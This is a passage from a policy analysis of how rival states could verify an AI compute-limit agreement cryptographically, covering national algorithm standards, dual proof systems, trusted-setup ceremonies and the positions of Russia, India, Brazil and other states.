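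China's Cryptography Law, in force since 2020, could limit the use of the SM algorithms in an AI agreement. The law treats them as commercial cryptography, which protects information that is not a state secret. State secrets require other kinds of cryptography, which are themselves secret under the law. If Beijing classified a military model's weights as a state secret, a Chinese laboratory might not be allowed to commit to them with SM3. It could hardly use a secret algorithm instead, because the verifying state couldn't check the proof. An agreement would probably have to exclude such models unless Chinese law made an explicit exception for them.

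Commercial data centres could face different rules. On 20 November 2026 TC260, the committee that had warned about AI outpacing human control, published a draft standard for cryptography in critical information infrastructure. ChinaTechNews' *China Seeks Public Comment on National Cryptography Standard for Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that this category includes communications, energy, finance, the defence industry and any other facility whose failure or data leaks could severely endanger national security. A large AI data centre might qualify, and its operator would then need the regulator's consent to add foreign cryptography.

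China is also choosing its own algorithms to resist quantum computers, which could eventually break both SM2 and ECDSA. The institute launched the programme in February 2025 and accepted new proposals for public-key algorithms and hashes from October 2025 to the end of April 2026. It invites public review and encourages international cooperation in design. In the Chinese text of its presentation, the institute also reserves the right to modify the winning algorithms, but the English text omits this. NIST modifies winners too, so this isn't necessarily suspicious, but foreign reviewers would have to examine the final version again.

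Some Chinese researchers consider the American choices weaker. Many of the new Western algorithms use lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, with extra algebraic structure that makes the algorithms faster. Wang Xiaoyun, a Tsinghua professor who helped break the NSA-designed hash SHA-1 in 2005, said this structure causes "some degree of security degradation" (Chen, 2026, *China likely to have standards for post-quantum crytography in 3 years*). Chinese designers have concentrated on lattices without this structure. Wang expects Chinese national standards within three years, so an agreement signed before then might have to rely on algorithms that China already plans to replace.

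State companies are also preparing to use domestic designs. In August 2026 Shanghai Jiao Tong University and a consortium led by China Telecom launched PQMagic, an open-source project meant to protect power grids, banks and telephone networks (ChinaTechNews' *China Counterattacks Western Quantum Threats With New Open-Source Cryptography Engine* (2026)).

The two countries' cryptographers are less separate than their standards. Yuchen Wang, in *PQC in China and the development of PQC in Tongsuo*, credits Jintai Ding of Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University as a co-inventor of ML-KEM, which NIST standardised in 2024. Ding also worked on the signature schemes UOV and SNOVA. Both were still in NIST's competition in May 2026, when it cut the field to nine (NIST, *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026). Open competitions let a rival's experts propose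 designs and attack other people's, which is an improvement on how Dual EC became a standard. But the host government still picks the winner, and nobody who finds an attack has to report it.

### The pattern in Russia's table

Russia's hash function Streebog and its cipher Kuznyechik share a substitution table, which scrambles data by replacing each of 256 possible values with another. About 10⁵⁰⁷ such tables are possible, and the designers never described how they chose theirs. Perrin's *Partitions in the S-Box of Streebog and Kuznyechik* found that the table belongs to a fairly small family with a simple algebraic structure, which a randomly chosen table would almost certainly lack.

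According to Perrin's *New Results on the Russian S-box* (2019), the designers claimed to have generated the table randomly. They told ISO that they had not enforced any secret structure, and that any table, including the one in AES, can be described in many ways. The second point is true, but few descriptions are as short as the one Perrin found. In *Structure in the S-box of the Russian algorithms (RFC 6986, RFC 7801)* (2019), Perrin concluded that the designers had deliberately used the structure without disclosing it.

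Perrin knew of no attack that exploits the pattern. *On the S-Box of Streebog and Kuznyechik* warns that the table might interact badly with another part of the algorithm, and that analysts could notice this only if they knew the table's structure. The evidence against the table is much weaker than the evidence against Dual EC, where the method of attack is public and only the secret number is missing. But a cautious American negotiator would probably refuse to rely on Streebog alone, just as a Russian one would refuse an unexplained NSA design.

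### Proving the same thing twice

Two states that distrust each other's algorithms could use both sets. China, for example, would use both an American and a Chinese proof system to prove that a training run stayed below 10²⁶ operations. The United States would accept the claim only if both proofs passed.

China would have to break both systems to cheat, but the United States could learn China's secrets if either proof leaked. Suppose, for illustration, that each state has a 10 per cent chance of being able to exploit the system it designed and a 1 per cent chance of being able to exploit the other's, and that these chances are independent. The table also includes a nested arrangement, in which China keeps the American proof to itself and sends only a Chinese proof that it holds an American proof that passes.

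| Arrangement, with China as host | Chance that China can forge a proof | Chance that the United States can learn the secrets |
|---|---|---|
| American system only | 1% | 10% |
| Chinese system only | 10% | 1% |
| Both, side by side | 0.1% | 10.9% |
| One proof inside the other | 10.9% | 0.1% |

If only one system is used, each state prefers its own, whether it is hiding secrets or checking a claim. Running both side by side almost eliminates forgery but exposes China's secrets slightly more than the American system alone would. Nesting them protects secrets better, because a spy has to break both systems, but it makes cheating easier, because a flaw in either one is enough. A verifying state worried mainly about hidden violations would want the proofs side by side, and a host worried about theft would want them nested.

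The host can reduce the leakage without the other side's agreement. The verifying state checks only the finished proof and doesn't need to know how the host generated the random numbers that hide its data. China could therefore use a Chinese generator even inside an American proof system. It could also combine the output of two generators so that a spy would have to predict both. Either step would defeat a backdoor like the one in Dual EC, which works only against users of that generator. The remaining risks are a flaw in the proof system itself and software that leaks.

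Independence is the weakest assumption in the table. SM3 is constructed much like SHA-256, so a new attack on one might also work on the other. Both proofs could also contain the same badly worded statement or omit the same check for numbers that wrap around. The two states would do better to choose proof systems built on different mathematics, with software written by separate teams. Proving would then take roughly twice as much computation, which is acceptable for an occasional safety test.

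### Could a state with stronger AI break a shared standard in secret?

The United States or China might also find a flaw that nobody planted. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better attack on HAWK, one of the nine signature schemes left in NIST's competition. HAWK's designers included researchers at Leiden University and the Dutch institute Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

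HAWK's security relies on the difficulty of recognising whether two lattices are the same apart from a rotation. Earlier work had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would make an attack possible, but nobody knew whether an attacker could find such a symmetry. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how copies of Claude searched the literature, ran experiments and exchanged ideas. One copy rejected the crucial idea too early, but another worked out how to use it. The search took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000, and the researcher supervising it was not an expert in lattices.

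For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break, and doubling the keys would restore their strength. But that would remove most of HAWK's efficiency advantage, and its designers withdrew it the day after the announcement. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The attack gives some support to Wang Xiaoyun's suspicion of extra structure, though Anthropic says the attack does not affect other lattice schemes.

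Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, gave the US government an advance copy, and published it in July. This was a responsible way to treat a scheme that nobody had deployed. But if the scheme had been protecting an AI agreement, Beijing would have wanted to know how long Washington had known about the attack and what it had done with it. A government that found such an attack itself could also keep it secret.

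In September 2026 someone named Lu factored RSA-260, a large number from a public list of code-breaking challenges that dates from 1991. Anyone can check the answer by multiplying the factors, but Scientific American reported that Lu has revealed almost nothing about the method. A state with a better method would have no reason to publish even the answer, so outsiders might learn still less.

The danger depends on the kind of proof. A cryptographer's blog post, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), argues that public-key schemes are more exposed to AI than ciphers such as AES, because they need rare mathematical objects with convenient structure and too few people have studied them. Cipher designers can simply make their constructions messy. Anthropic's model also improved an attack on AES, but only on a version with 7 of its 10 rounds, and that attack would still need 2¹⁰⁵ chosen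 messages.

This is another reason to prefer proof systems built on hashes, such as Sable and FlashProve. But many proof systems use newer hashes instead of SHA-256 or SM3 because they take less computation to prove. The model found small gains in attacking one of these, Poseidon. Anthropic estimates the gains at less than tenfold, which would reduce a hash's strength by about three bits. That is harmless for now, though Poseidon is much newer than SHA-256 and has had less scrutiny.

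Proving everything under two cryptographic systems would protect less against an AI that can break them than against a planted backdoor. Suppose the United States had a 20 per cent chance of secretly breaking each system. If the chances were independent, it would have a 4 per cent chance of breaking both, which would let it forge proofs to China. But a model that can break one system is more likely to break the other. If success against the first raised the chance against the second to 50 per cent, the chance of breaking both would be 10 per cent.

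A secret lead might not last long. According to the blog post, the HAWK attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of known tools, so a rival with a similar model could find it too. Before adopting an algorithm, both states could use their best models to attack it, publish the results, and repeat this every year. They could also choose larger keys than they seem to need. Neither could prove that it had published everything it found, but each would have to assume that the other might soon find whatever it had withheld.

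Keeping the information behind a proof secret is harder than preventing forgery. A host can forge a proof only if it has an attack before the check, but a spy can store today's proofs and wait years for an AI model that can extract what they hide. The host could keep the proofs in the jointly guarded room and release only the verdict, but third countries could not then check the proofs.

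## Can rival states generate proof parameters together?

Some of the most compact proof systems must generate their parameters from a secret number, usually called τ (tau), rather than from a public rule. Anyone who knows τ can forge proofs. If the United States generated the parameters alone, China could never be sure that it had deleted τ. Cryptographers therefore hold ceremonies in which each party contributes a secret factor. τ is the product of these factors, so nobody can learn it unless all the parties collude.

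### What the secret is for

With parameters made from τ, a host can prove a fact about a committed record with a single 48-byte point on an elliptic curve, however long the record is. The parameters are a string of points, each the previous one multiplied by τ. In *How do trusted setups work?*, Buterin (2022), the co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, explains that this hidden relationship makes one quick check enough. If the points were unrelated, a checker would have to go through every one, because changing a single point would change what the commitment stood for.

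In a small example, the remainders of the powers of 2 after dividing by 23 are 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12, 1, and then they repeat. These 11 numbers form a group of order 11. Because the sequence repeats every 11 powers, only an exponent's remainder after dividing by 11 matters. If τ is 5, the parameters are 2 raised to the powers τ, τ² and τ³, which come to 9, 8 and 16.

Suppose the host's record is the numbers 3 and 2. The host commits to it by computing 2³ × 9², which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 23. It doesn't need to know τ to do this. But a host that knows τ is 5 can see that 3 + 2 × 5 and 8 + 1 × 5 both equal 13, so the record 8, 1 has the same commitment (2⁸ × 9¹ also leaves 4). Such a host could commit to one log of its training run and later prove things about another.

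Knowing τ lets someone forge proofs, but it doesn't normally reveal the secrets behind other people's proofs, so a bad ceremony mainly endangers the verifying state. The host's risk is that the parameters are malformed. This could leak one bit of its secret data to the verifier, according to *SoK*, a survey of more than 40 ceremonies by Wang, Cohney and Bonneau. The host can avoid this by checking the parameters before using them.

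### A ceremony with three states

Three states could produce the same parameters without any of them knowing that τ is 5. They start with τ = 1, which everybody knows, and take turns changing it. Each state draws a number from 1 to 10, raises the three published numbers to the power of that number, its square and its cube respectively, and passes on the results. State B, for example, draws 4 and raises them to the 4th, 16th and 64th powers.

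| Turn | Factor drawn in secret | Combined secret | Published parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 1 | 2, 2, 2 |
| State A | 3 | 3 | 8, 6, 9 |
| State B | 4 | 12, which leaves 1 | 2, 2, 2 |
| State C | 5 | 60, which leaves 5 | 9, 8, 16 |

Suppose A and B pool their factors. These multiply to 12, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11, so τ must equal the number C drew. C could have drawn any of ten numbers, few enough for A and B to try each one until they got the published 9. The groups used in real ceremonies have more than 10⁷⁶ members, and nobody knows a practical way to find τ in one of them with an ordinary computer.

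Each state also publishes evidence that it followed the rules. According to Nikolaenko and Ragsdale's *On-Chain Trusted Setup Ceremony*, each state must prove that it knows the factor it multiplied in, that its numbers are successive powers of a single secret, and that its factor isn't zero, because a zero would erase everyone else's contribution. Without this evidence, C could discard the work of A and B and publish parameters built from its own number alone. The checkers use a pairing, an operation that shows whether two pairs of curve points have the same ratio without revealing the ratio. They combine thousands of points using random weights and test the combination rather than each point separately.

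Finally, each state destroys its factor. It can't prove that it has done so, because digital data is easy to copy, but the ceremony doesn't require proof. If just one participant draws its factor at random, keeps it secret and destroys it, the others can't reconstruct τ even if they all collude. China therefore wouldn't have to trust the American contribution as long as it handled its own properly. A state that didn't take part would have to trust at least one of the participants.

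To handle its factor properly, a state must draw it unpredictably. If China's computer used a random number generator like Dual EC, whoever held the backdoor might be able to predict China's factor, and China's honesty would then not protect anyone who relied on the parameters.

### Zcash and Ethereum

Zcash is a digital currency that hides who pays whom. Its proofs show that a hidden payment doesn't create money out of nothing, so anyone who knew τ could counterfeit coins. Six people took part in its first ceremony, called Sprout, in 2016. According to Wang and colleagues, they included Edward Snowden and Peter Todd, a software developer critical of the ceremony. The participants did the secret calculations on computers that never went online, exchanged data on discs and destroyed the machines afterwards, Todd with a blowtorch. A weakness of the design was that the organisers had to fix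 the list of participants in advance, and any of the six could have stopped the ceremony by leaving.

The serious flaw was in the mathematics of the protocol, which Zcash had taken from a research paper. The paper included unnecessary numbers in the parameters, and anyone who had them could turn a valid proof of one statement into a proof of a false one without knowing τ. Proofs could therefore have been forged even if all six participants were honest.

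Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at Zcash, found the flaw in March 2018. The company removed the ceremony's transcript, which contained the extra numbers, from public view, but it couldn't recall copies people had already downloaded. Fortune (2019) reported that only four people knew about the flaw. According to NVD's *CVE-2019-7167* (2019), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, an upgrade fixed the problem on 28 October 2018. Zcash told the public the following February. There is no evidence that anyone used the flaw, but Zcash's privacy makes it impossible to be certain. The secrecy was reasonable for a currency, but under an arms-control agreement, a government that found such a flaw first could have forged proofs during the seven months before the fix.

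The upgrade relied on a second ceremony, Sapling, which had 87 participants in one phase and 91 in the other. It used a newer design, now standard, in which contributors can join and leave and organisers no longer have to select them in advance (Pruden and Matlala, 2021). One pair of participants generated their random numbers in an aeroplane, using a Geiger counter and graphite dust from the Chernobyl reactor.

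Ethereum's ceremony in 2023 was far larger. The Ethereum Foundation (2024) counted 141,416 contributions over 208 days. Many came from people using several linked accounts, so the total overstates how many independent people someone would have to corrupt, although the extra factors can't weaken the result. Contributors could choose among about ten independently written programs, so a bug in one would not expose everybody's factors. Two firms audited parts of the system. One audit, Sigma Prime's *Ethereum Foundation KZG Ceremony Security Assessment*, found 15 issues, one of them critical. The full transcript is still public.

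zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* describes two smaller services, Veil and Foom, that skipped the last phase of their setup. The software gives two of the parameters the same placeholder value, and the last phase should change one of them. If they stay equal, parts of the verification formula cancel out, and anyone can forge a proof from public information. In 2026 a thief emptied Veil of about $5,000, and friendly hackers removed about $1.4 million from Foom before a thief could. A state should therefore check the finished parameters as well as each contribution.

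### If governments held a ceremony

A ceremony between governments could be much smaller than Ethereum's, because each state protects itself by taking part. Ten participants would be plenty if they included the United States, China and a few states that neither could control. In one long-running ceremony, whose files total 97 gigabytes, each contribution took about 24 hours. Ten states could finish a similar ceremony in two weeks, including a few days for checking.

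The governments would first agree on a curve and a file format. Each would then write its own program, buy its own computers from ordinary shops and generate its factor with hardware it trusted. It would also check every other state's evidence with its own software. If all the states ran one approved program, a bug in it could leak every factor.

Observers are less useful here than in most arms control, and they could do harm. A foreign observer near the computer might learn the factor from its electrical emissions or its sound, since a phone can pick up vibrations from a processor. A state could reasonably keep foreigners out of the room until it had destroyed the machine and then show them the remains, or it could let observers from a neutral country watch the whole process. Either option could reassure states that had not taken part, but no observer can rule out a hidden copy of the factor.

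The public transcript matters more. Every ceremony that Wang and colleagues examined relied on a central coordinator, who could lose records or refuse contributions. Many projects have not kept their intermediate results, and some have lost even the final ones. Nikolaenko and Ragsdale replaced the coordinator with a program on the Ethereum blockchain, but its parameters were limited to 64 kilobytes, far too small for a large AI model. Governments could instead publish their contributions on their own websites and each keep a complete copy of the transcript. If Washington altered a Chinese contribution, its copy would no longer match the others.

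After the last turn, the states could multiply in a public random value so that the last participant can't steer the result by trying many factors and keeping the one it likes best. This adds no secrecy. If the public value in the toy ceremony were 7, τ would change from 5 to the remainder of 35, which is 2, and anyone who knew the 5 could work out the 2. The states could produce the value with the same commit-and-reveal method as the proposed network tap. A state that disliked the result might refuse to reveal its number, but the others could go on without it. Cryptographers have since shown that a slight bias in the parameters doesn't let anyone forge proofs, so this step is desirable but not essential.

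A state that leaves midway does little technical damage. If it leaves before its turn, the others skip it, and if it stops during its turn, they wait for an agreed time and continue from the last valid parameters. Once it has contributed, the others don't need it again, and it can't withdraw its factor or disable the parameters, whereas a chip designer can revoke a certificate. Politically, though, if China or the United States left before its turn, that would defeat the purpose, because the remaining participants might all be on the other side. Some proof systems would let the absent state add a factor years later, but commitments made in the meantime would still depend on the older parameters.

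The choice of proof system also determines how often the states would have to meet. Groth16 produces proofs of only 128 bytes, but it needs new contributions for each program the host wants to prove results from. If the states revised a safety test, they might need another ceremony. With a universal system such as PLONK, one ceremony covers any program up to a maximum size. Parameters of about 40 gigabytes allow each commitment to cover roughly 268 million numbers, so a model with 405 billion weights would need about 1,500 commitments.

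### Proofs that need no secret

Other proof systems don't use τ. Their public parameters come from an open rule, or they need almost no parameters beyond a choice of hash, so there is no secret to destroy. The table compares three ways of proving a fact about a committed record of 268 million numbers. The sizes for KZG and Bulletproofs follow from formulas collected by Wang and colleagues.

| Method | Secret setup | Size of the proof | Work needed to check it | Could a large quantum computer break it? |
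|---|---|---|---|---|
| KZG, used by PLONK | yes | 48 bytes | the same for any record | yes |
| Bulletproofs | no | about 1.8 kilobytes | grows in proportion to the record | yes |
| FRI, built on hashes | no | hundreds of kilobytes to a few megabytes | grows slowly | probably not |

The hash-based proof is thousands of times larger than the KZG proof. That is a problem for a blockchain, where thousands of computers may have to store or check every proof. It would hardly matter to two governments, which could send a thousand one-megabyte proofs over a 100-megabit connection in 80 seconds. The speed of producing proofs would matter more for AI. Wang and colleagues say that secret setups also make this faster, but the hash-based Sable and FlashProve are among the fastest recent systems for AI.

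A quantum computer could also break parameters that depend on a secret. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, estimate that a machine with fewer than half a million physical qubits could break a widely used elliptic curve in minutes. That is nearly 20 times fewer than earlier estimates. Nobody has built such a machine, but its owner would need to use it only once to recover τ from the published parameters. After that, an ordinary computer could forge proofs, even if the ceremony had been honest. The verifying state could still rely on proofs it had received before such a machine existed, but not on new ones.

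A proof system that needs no secret can still have other flaws. Zcash's newer payment system, Orchard, needed no ceremony, yet from May 2022 until June 2026 it contained an error that would have allowed unlimited counterfeiting. The proof's rules failed to constrain one of the values in a multiplication, so a forger could use a false value and still pass (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026, *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability*). Hornby found the error with an AI model's help, one day after the model's release. Nobody can tell from the cryptography alone whether someone had exploited it earlier. The security firm OtterSec also reported in 2026 that it had broken six systems for proving that a computer ran a program correctly (*Unfaithful claims*).

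Where hash-based systems would work, a ceremony would add little diplomatic value. It would give two suspicious governments another event to dispute and parameters that a quantum computer might one day make insecure. Their cryptographers could spend the same months trying to break each other's software, which both Zcash flaws suggest is the greater danger.

There is still a reasonable case for holding a ceremony. It is one of the few joint projects in which neither rival has to trust the other, and officials could point to it as a visible success. A ceremony might also be worth the trouble if one state wanted to wrap another's proof system inside its own. Small proofs would be useful there because the outer proof has to repeat the work of checking the inner one.

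Generating shared random numbers would be an easier way to build confidence, though. The United States and China would need these numbers anyway, for example to choose which chips to inspect or which parts of a training run to recompute. They could generate them together in public by the same commit-and-reveal method. Their officials would get much the same practice in running independent software and checking a common record, and neither side would have a secret to destroy.

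## Where do Russia and the nonaligned states stand?

If the United States and China agreed to limit training runs, a developer in either country could try to rent chips elsewhere. The UN Scientific Advisory Board names this as a way around checks that rely on chip location or shipping records. Governments outside the agreement could therefore weaken it. Many of them have said who should govern AI, but Russia, India, Brazil and the main Gulf and Southeast Asian governments seem not to have said publicly whether they would let foreigners verify what their own data centres do.

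### Russia's fear of a foreign button

On 26 November 2026 Vladimir Putin told a Moscow conference that Russia must avoid a situation where outsiders "press a button, and everything stops working". He added, according to Kommersant, that it would be no less dangerous if they secretly used the software for their own purposes. His example was foreign suppliers leaving Russia, but China raised the same fears of a remote off switch and a backdoor about Nvidia's H20 chip. Russia would almost certainly reject verification hardware that depended on American keys.

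The state broadcaster RT also quotes Putin as saying that Russia must decide for itself what safety, quality and behaviour to require of its models. Taken literally, this would rule out safety tests written abroad, though not a limit on computing power. But Putin was arguing against dependence on foreign technology and the values it carries, so the remark is weak evidence of Russia's position on a treaty.

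Russian diplomats mostly talk about who makes the rules. In July 2026 deputy foreign minister Alexander Alimov said that AI belonged in the UN rather than in closed formats, because only the UN could guarantee sovereign equality and non-interference, according to Sputnik's *Individual Countries, Companies Must Not Monopolize AI* (2026). Less than two weeks later he told the news agency RIA Novosti that Russia rejected attempts by "some capitals" to impose their standards and to use sanctions to deny developing countries computing power. A verification scheme designed by Washington and Beijing alone would be the kind of closed format Alimov objected to.

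Russia has also warned about the AI race itself. In September 2025, its deputy UN envoy, Dmitry Polyansky, compared it to the arms race and said it could create existential risks (TASS's *Russia’s permanent mission to UN warns of existential risks for humanity*). A country that is far behind has an interest in limits on the leaders. But when Putin, Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen, the topics Xinhua listed from their joint declaration included nuclear risk and energy security, but not AI (*Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump*, 2026).

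### Does Russia have enough chips to matter?

The United States and its allies have banned sales of advanced chips to Russia since 2022, and TSMC stopped making the processors that Russian companies had designed. Russia's own factories are roughly two decades behind TSMC's, so its AI companies depend on imported chips, which now have to come through intermediaries. Sberbank's Christofari Neo, one of the country's best-known AI supercomputers, has about 700 older Nvidia chips. Even if those chips ran at the rate assumed for the illustrative agreement, which is faster than they can run, the supercomputer would take 11 years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

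Putin wants to use Russia's nuclear power to expand its AI computing, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Putin links nuclear buildout to Russia's AI ambitions*. But chips are hard for Russia to get, while electricity is plentiful.

Russia's consent could matter even though it has a small share of the world's chips. A forbidden run could be completed in about 290 days with 10,000 chips, which is 0.05 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips. A state with 1 per cent of them could do it in two weeks. Russia's importance therefore depends on whether it can make about 10,000 modern chips work together, and there is no reliable public count of the chips it has.

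The United States and China could start an agreement without Russia. Satellites would probably find a large Russian data centre, and the two countries could agree to keep large numbers of chips from reaching states outside the agreement. This limit would require more of China than of Russia, since Huawei would be the natural supplier to those states once it could meet demand at home. Russia's consent would become necessary if it acquired large numbers of chips anyway or rented out data centre space to foreign developers. Its consent would also matter if the agreement relied on the UN Security Council to punish violators, because Russia has a veto there regardless of how many chips it owns.

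Russia's suspension of New START suggests that, if it did join, it might stop cooperating over an unrelated dispute. That would be less dangerous with a few thousand chips than with a large nuclear arsenal.

### What India and Brazil refused

The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 keep their weapons. Every other member must go without nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspections of all its nuclear material. India never signed, and in 1998 Jaswant Singh, soon to be its foreign minister, called the system "nuclear apartheid".

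India has been much more willing to accept inspectors under other terms. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which applies the same rules to everyone, then declared a stockpile and destroyed it under international inspection by 2009. In 2008 the countries that export nuclear technology lifted their ban on trade with India in return for IAEA inspections at civilian reactors that India selected. India therefore seems to have objected mainly to unequal status, and it was willing to compromise even on that in exchange for fuel and technology.

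Brazil joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1998 but has refused the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA adopted in 1997 after discovering how much Iraq had hidden. The protocol requires states to report more of their nuclear activities and lets inspectors visit more places at short notice to look for undeclared work. In its 2008 defence strategy, Brazil said it would accept no further restrictions until the nuclear powers made progress on their own disarmament.

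Brazil also wanted to protect its technology. In 2004 it put panels around the centrifuges at its new uranium enrichment plant at Resende so that IAEA inspectors couldn't see them. Critics suspected that Brazil was hiding where the design had come from. After months of argument, Brazil and the agency agreed that inspectors could check the pipes and the uranium entering and leaving, while the centrifuges stayed covered. The proposed network taps for data centres would similarly monitor what enters and leaves, but data is harder to account for than uranium because it can be copied.

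An AI agreement could easily repeat the treaty's division by date. For example, it might let states that had already trained models above 10²⁶ operations keep using them, but bar all other states from training one. India would immediately see the similarity to the treaty. The United States came close to such a division in January 2025 with its AI Diffusion Rule, which let 18 allies buy AI chips almost freely, barred China and Russia, and capped sales to most other countries, including India, Brazil and the Gulf states. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before most of it took effect.

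### Neighbours who inspect each other

Brazil accepted intrusive inspections from Argentina. The two countries had been rivals for regional leadership, and both had built enrichment plants in secret. After their military governments fell, their presidents began visiting each other's nuclear sites. In 1991, before either country had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they set up the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), through which each country's inspectors visit the other's plants.

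The agency applies the same rules to both countries, and each learns about as much as it reveals. Neither country had nuclear weapons, so the inspectors could not expose an arsenal to attack. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, each country's other secrets had also become less valuable to its neighbour once the two stopped preparing for conflict. As with the Soviet reversal in the 1980s, the political change came before the inspections.

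Two friendly neighbours could also cover for each other, so in December 1991 the IAEA signed an agreement with both countries and ABACC that lets it inspect too and reach its own conclusions. In 2011 the nuclear exporters accepted this arrangement as an alternative to the Additional Protocol in their rules on selling enrichment technology. This gave Brazil much of the benefit of signing the protocol, even though it still objected to it.

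### Seats at several tables

Governments with few AI chips have mostly asked for a voice and for access. According to the United Nations' *Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It*, the president of Somalia warned of "digital colonialism" at the Security Council in September 2025, and the Algerian foreign minister said that Africa had 18 per cent of the world's people but 1 per cent of its data storage and processing capacity. Panama called for an international framework to ensure transparency and equal access. None of these requests requires inspections, though a government might well want better evidence about the models it is asked to rely on.

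The UN General Assembly had created two bodies the month before. One is a panel of 40 scientists who assess the evidence on AI, and the other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva in July 2026. Neither has inspectors, and both cover only non-military uses of AI. Interfax (2025) reported that Russia's foreign ministry nevertheless gave them "special attention" at a meeting on how to promote its approach to AI.

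China's alternative, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, began with 29 members, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and ten African countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* and China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). The organization is outside the UN system, though the UN secretary-general attended the signing. Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026) lists joint research and reducing inequalities among the organization's aims. China also promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years.

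Membership in WAICO is poor evidence that a state has taken China's side. Silva (2026), in *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out*, describes Brazil's decision to join as a hedge between the two powers. India stayed out. The Week's opinion article *The geopolitics of AI* (2026) suggests that security concerns and India's other alignments may explain why, and raises the concern that India will lose influence over the rules. India's border dispute with China gives it a reason to be wary of an organisation based in Shanghai, much as Brazil was wary of an inspectorate it associated with the nuclear powers.

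In November 2026 the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to a Financial Times report cited in EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*. EconoTimes does not name the partners. India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates had joined Pax Silica, an earlier American-led group on supply chains, at the start of that year.

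This pact would be a poor starting point for verification. Its members want to protect their technology from China, but an AI agreement would require China to report its chips to them. Beijing might also see a nonaligned state that joined the pact as a less neutral inspector.

### Buyers who accept the conditions

So far, governments that want American chips have mostly accepted the conditions attached to them. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi with close ties to the government, removed Huawei equipment and sold its Chinese investments before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state company, to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each if they met security and reporting requirements. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring permits to export American AI chips or move them through the country, after the US pressed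 it to stop chips from being smuggled to China.

Malaysia has also looked for alternatives. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced a national AI project using Huawei chips, but the government backed away from the announcement within about a day. None of these governments appears to have responded publicly to Nvidia's new tracking rule.

*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS, expects more resistance if Congress requires location checks through the Chip Security Act. It argues that buyers in Asia and the Middle East may turn to suppliers that seem more neutral, and notes that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland reconsidered buying American F-35 fighters partly because of American control over the software. Switching chip suppliers would be difficult in practice. CSIS expects companies in countries such as France, Germany and Israel to benefit, but none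 of them yet sells a close substitute for Nvidia's best chips, and Huawei can't meet demand even in China.

A state that accepts export conditions also won't necessarily accept arms-control checks. The United Arab Emirates reports to the United States because it gets chips in return. Reporting to China as well would bring it no obvious benefit and might upset the United States. The export conditions depend on politics too. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported in a headline that Washington had relaxed its chip restrictions on the Emirates after their support in the Iran conflict. China could hardly rely on checks that the United States might loosen to reward a friend.

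### Hosts and voters

An agreement needs different things from a state with large data centres and a state with almost none. G42's 35,000 chips could reach 10²⁶ operations in under 83 days, so the verifying states need to know what those chips are doing. India's public AI programme offered more than 38,000 chips by late 2025. They are spread over several companies and some are fairly weak, but the same number of modern chips in one place could reach that total in 76 days. Laos or Cameroon could refuse every inspection for now without leaving a serious gap in verification. Their support would still make the rules harder to dismiss as a private arrangement between two powers.

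Host states have a further problem, because many of the secrets in their data centres belong to foreign tenants. CSIS notes that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American university or a Chinese military contractor, and its location would not show which. The verifying state would need the cloud company to reveal who had rented the chips, and perhaps to keep records of the work done on them.

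The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before a large training run, and the cloud company would confirm the notification before providing the chips. Only developers from participating countries could rent that many chips, so countries would have a commercial reason to join. The country hosting the chips would not have to open its military sites. However, a cloud company that wanted the business could still provide the chips without confirming the notification.

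| Arrangement | For a state that hosts large data centres | For a state with few chips |
|---|---|---|
| US–China scheme | It may have to comply to keep getting chips | It has no say |
| International body | It faces the same rules as the great powers, but more inspectors | It gets a vote, and perhaps training and access |
| Regional inspection | Its neighbours may see foreign tenants' secrets | There is little to inspect |
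| Shared proofs | Tenants keep their secrets but must produce the proofs | It can check the great powers' claims itself |

An international body would probably suit most of these governments best, if its rules also applied to Washington and Beijing. India's record under the Chemical Weapons Convention is the strongest evidence for this. States with few chips would want something in return, as non-nuclear states did under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promised them help with peaceful nuclear energy. For AI, that might be cheap access to computing power or a share in testing the leading models. But the American delegate told the Security Council in 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control" of AI by international bodies, so a body with real powers would be hard to create.

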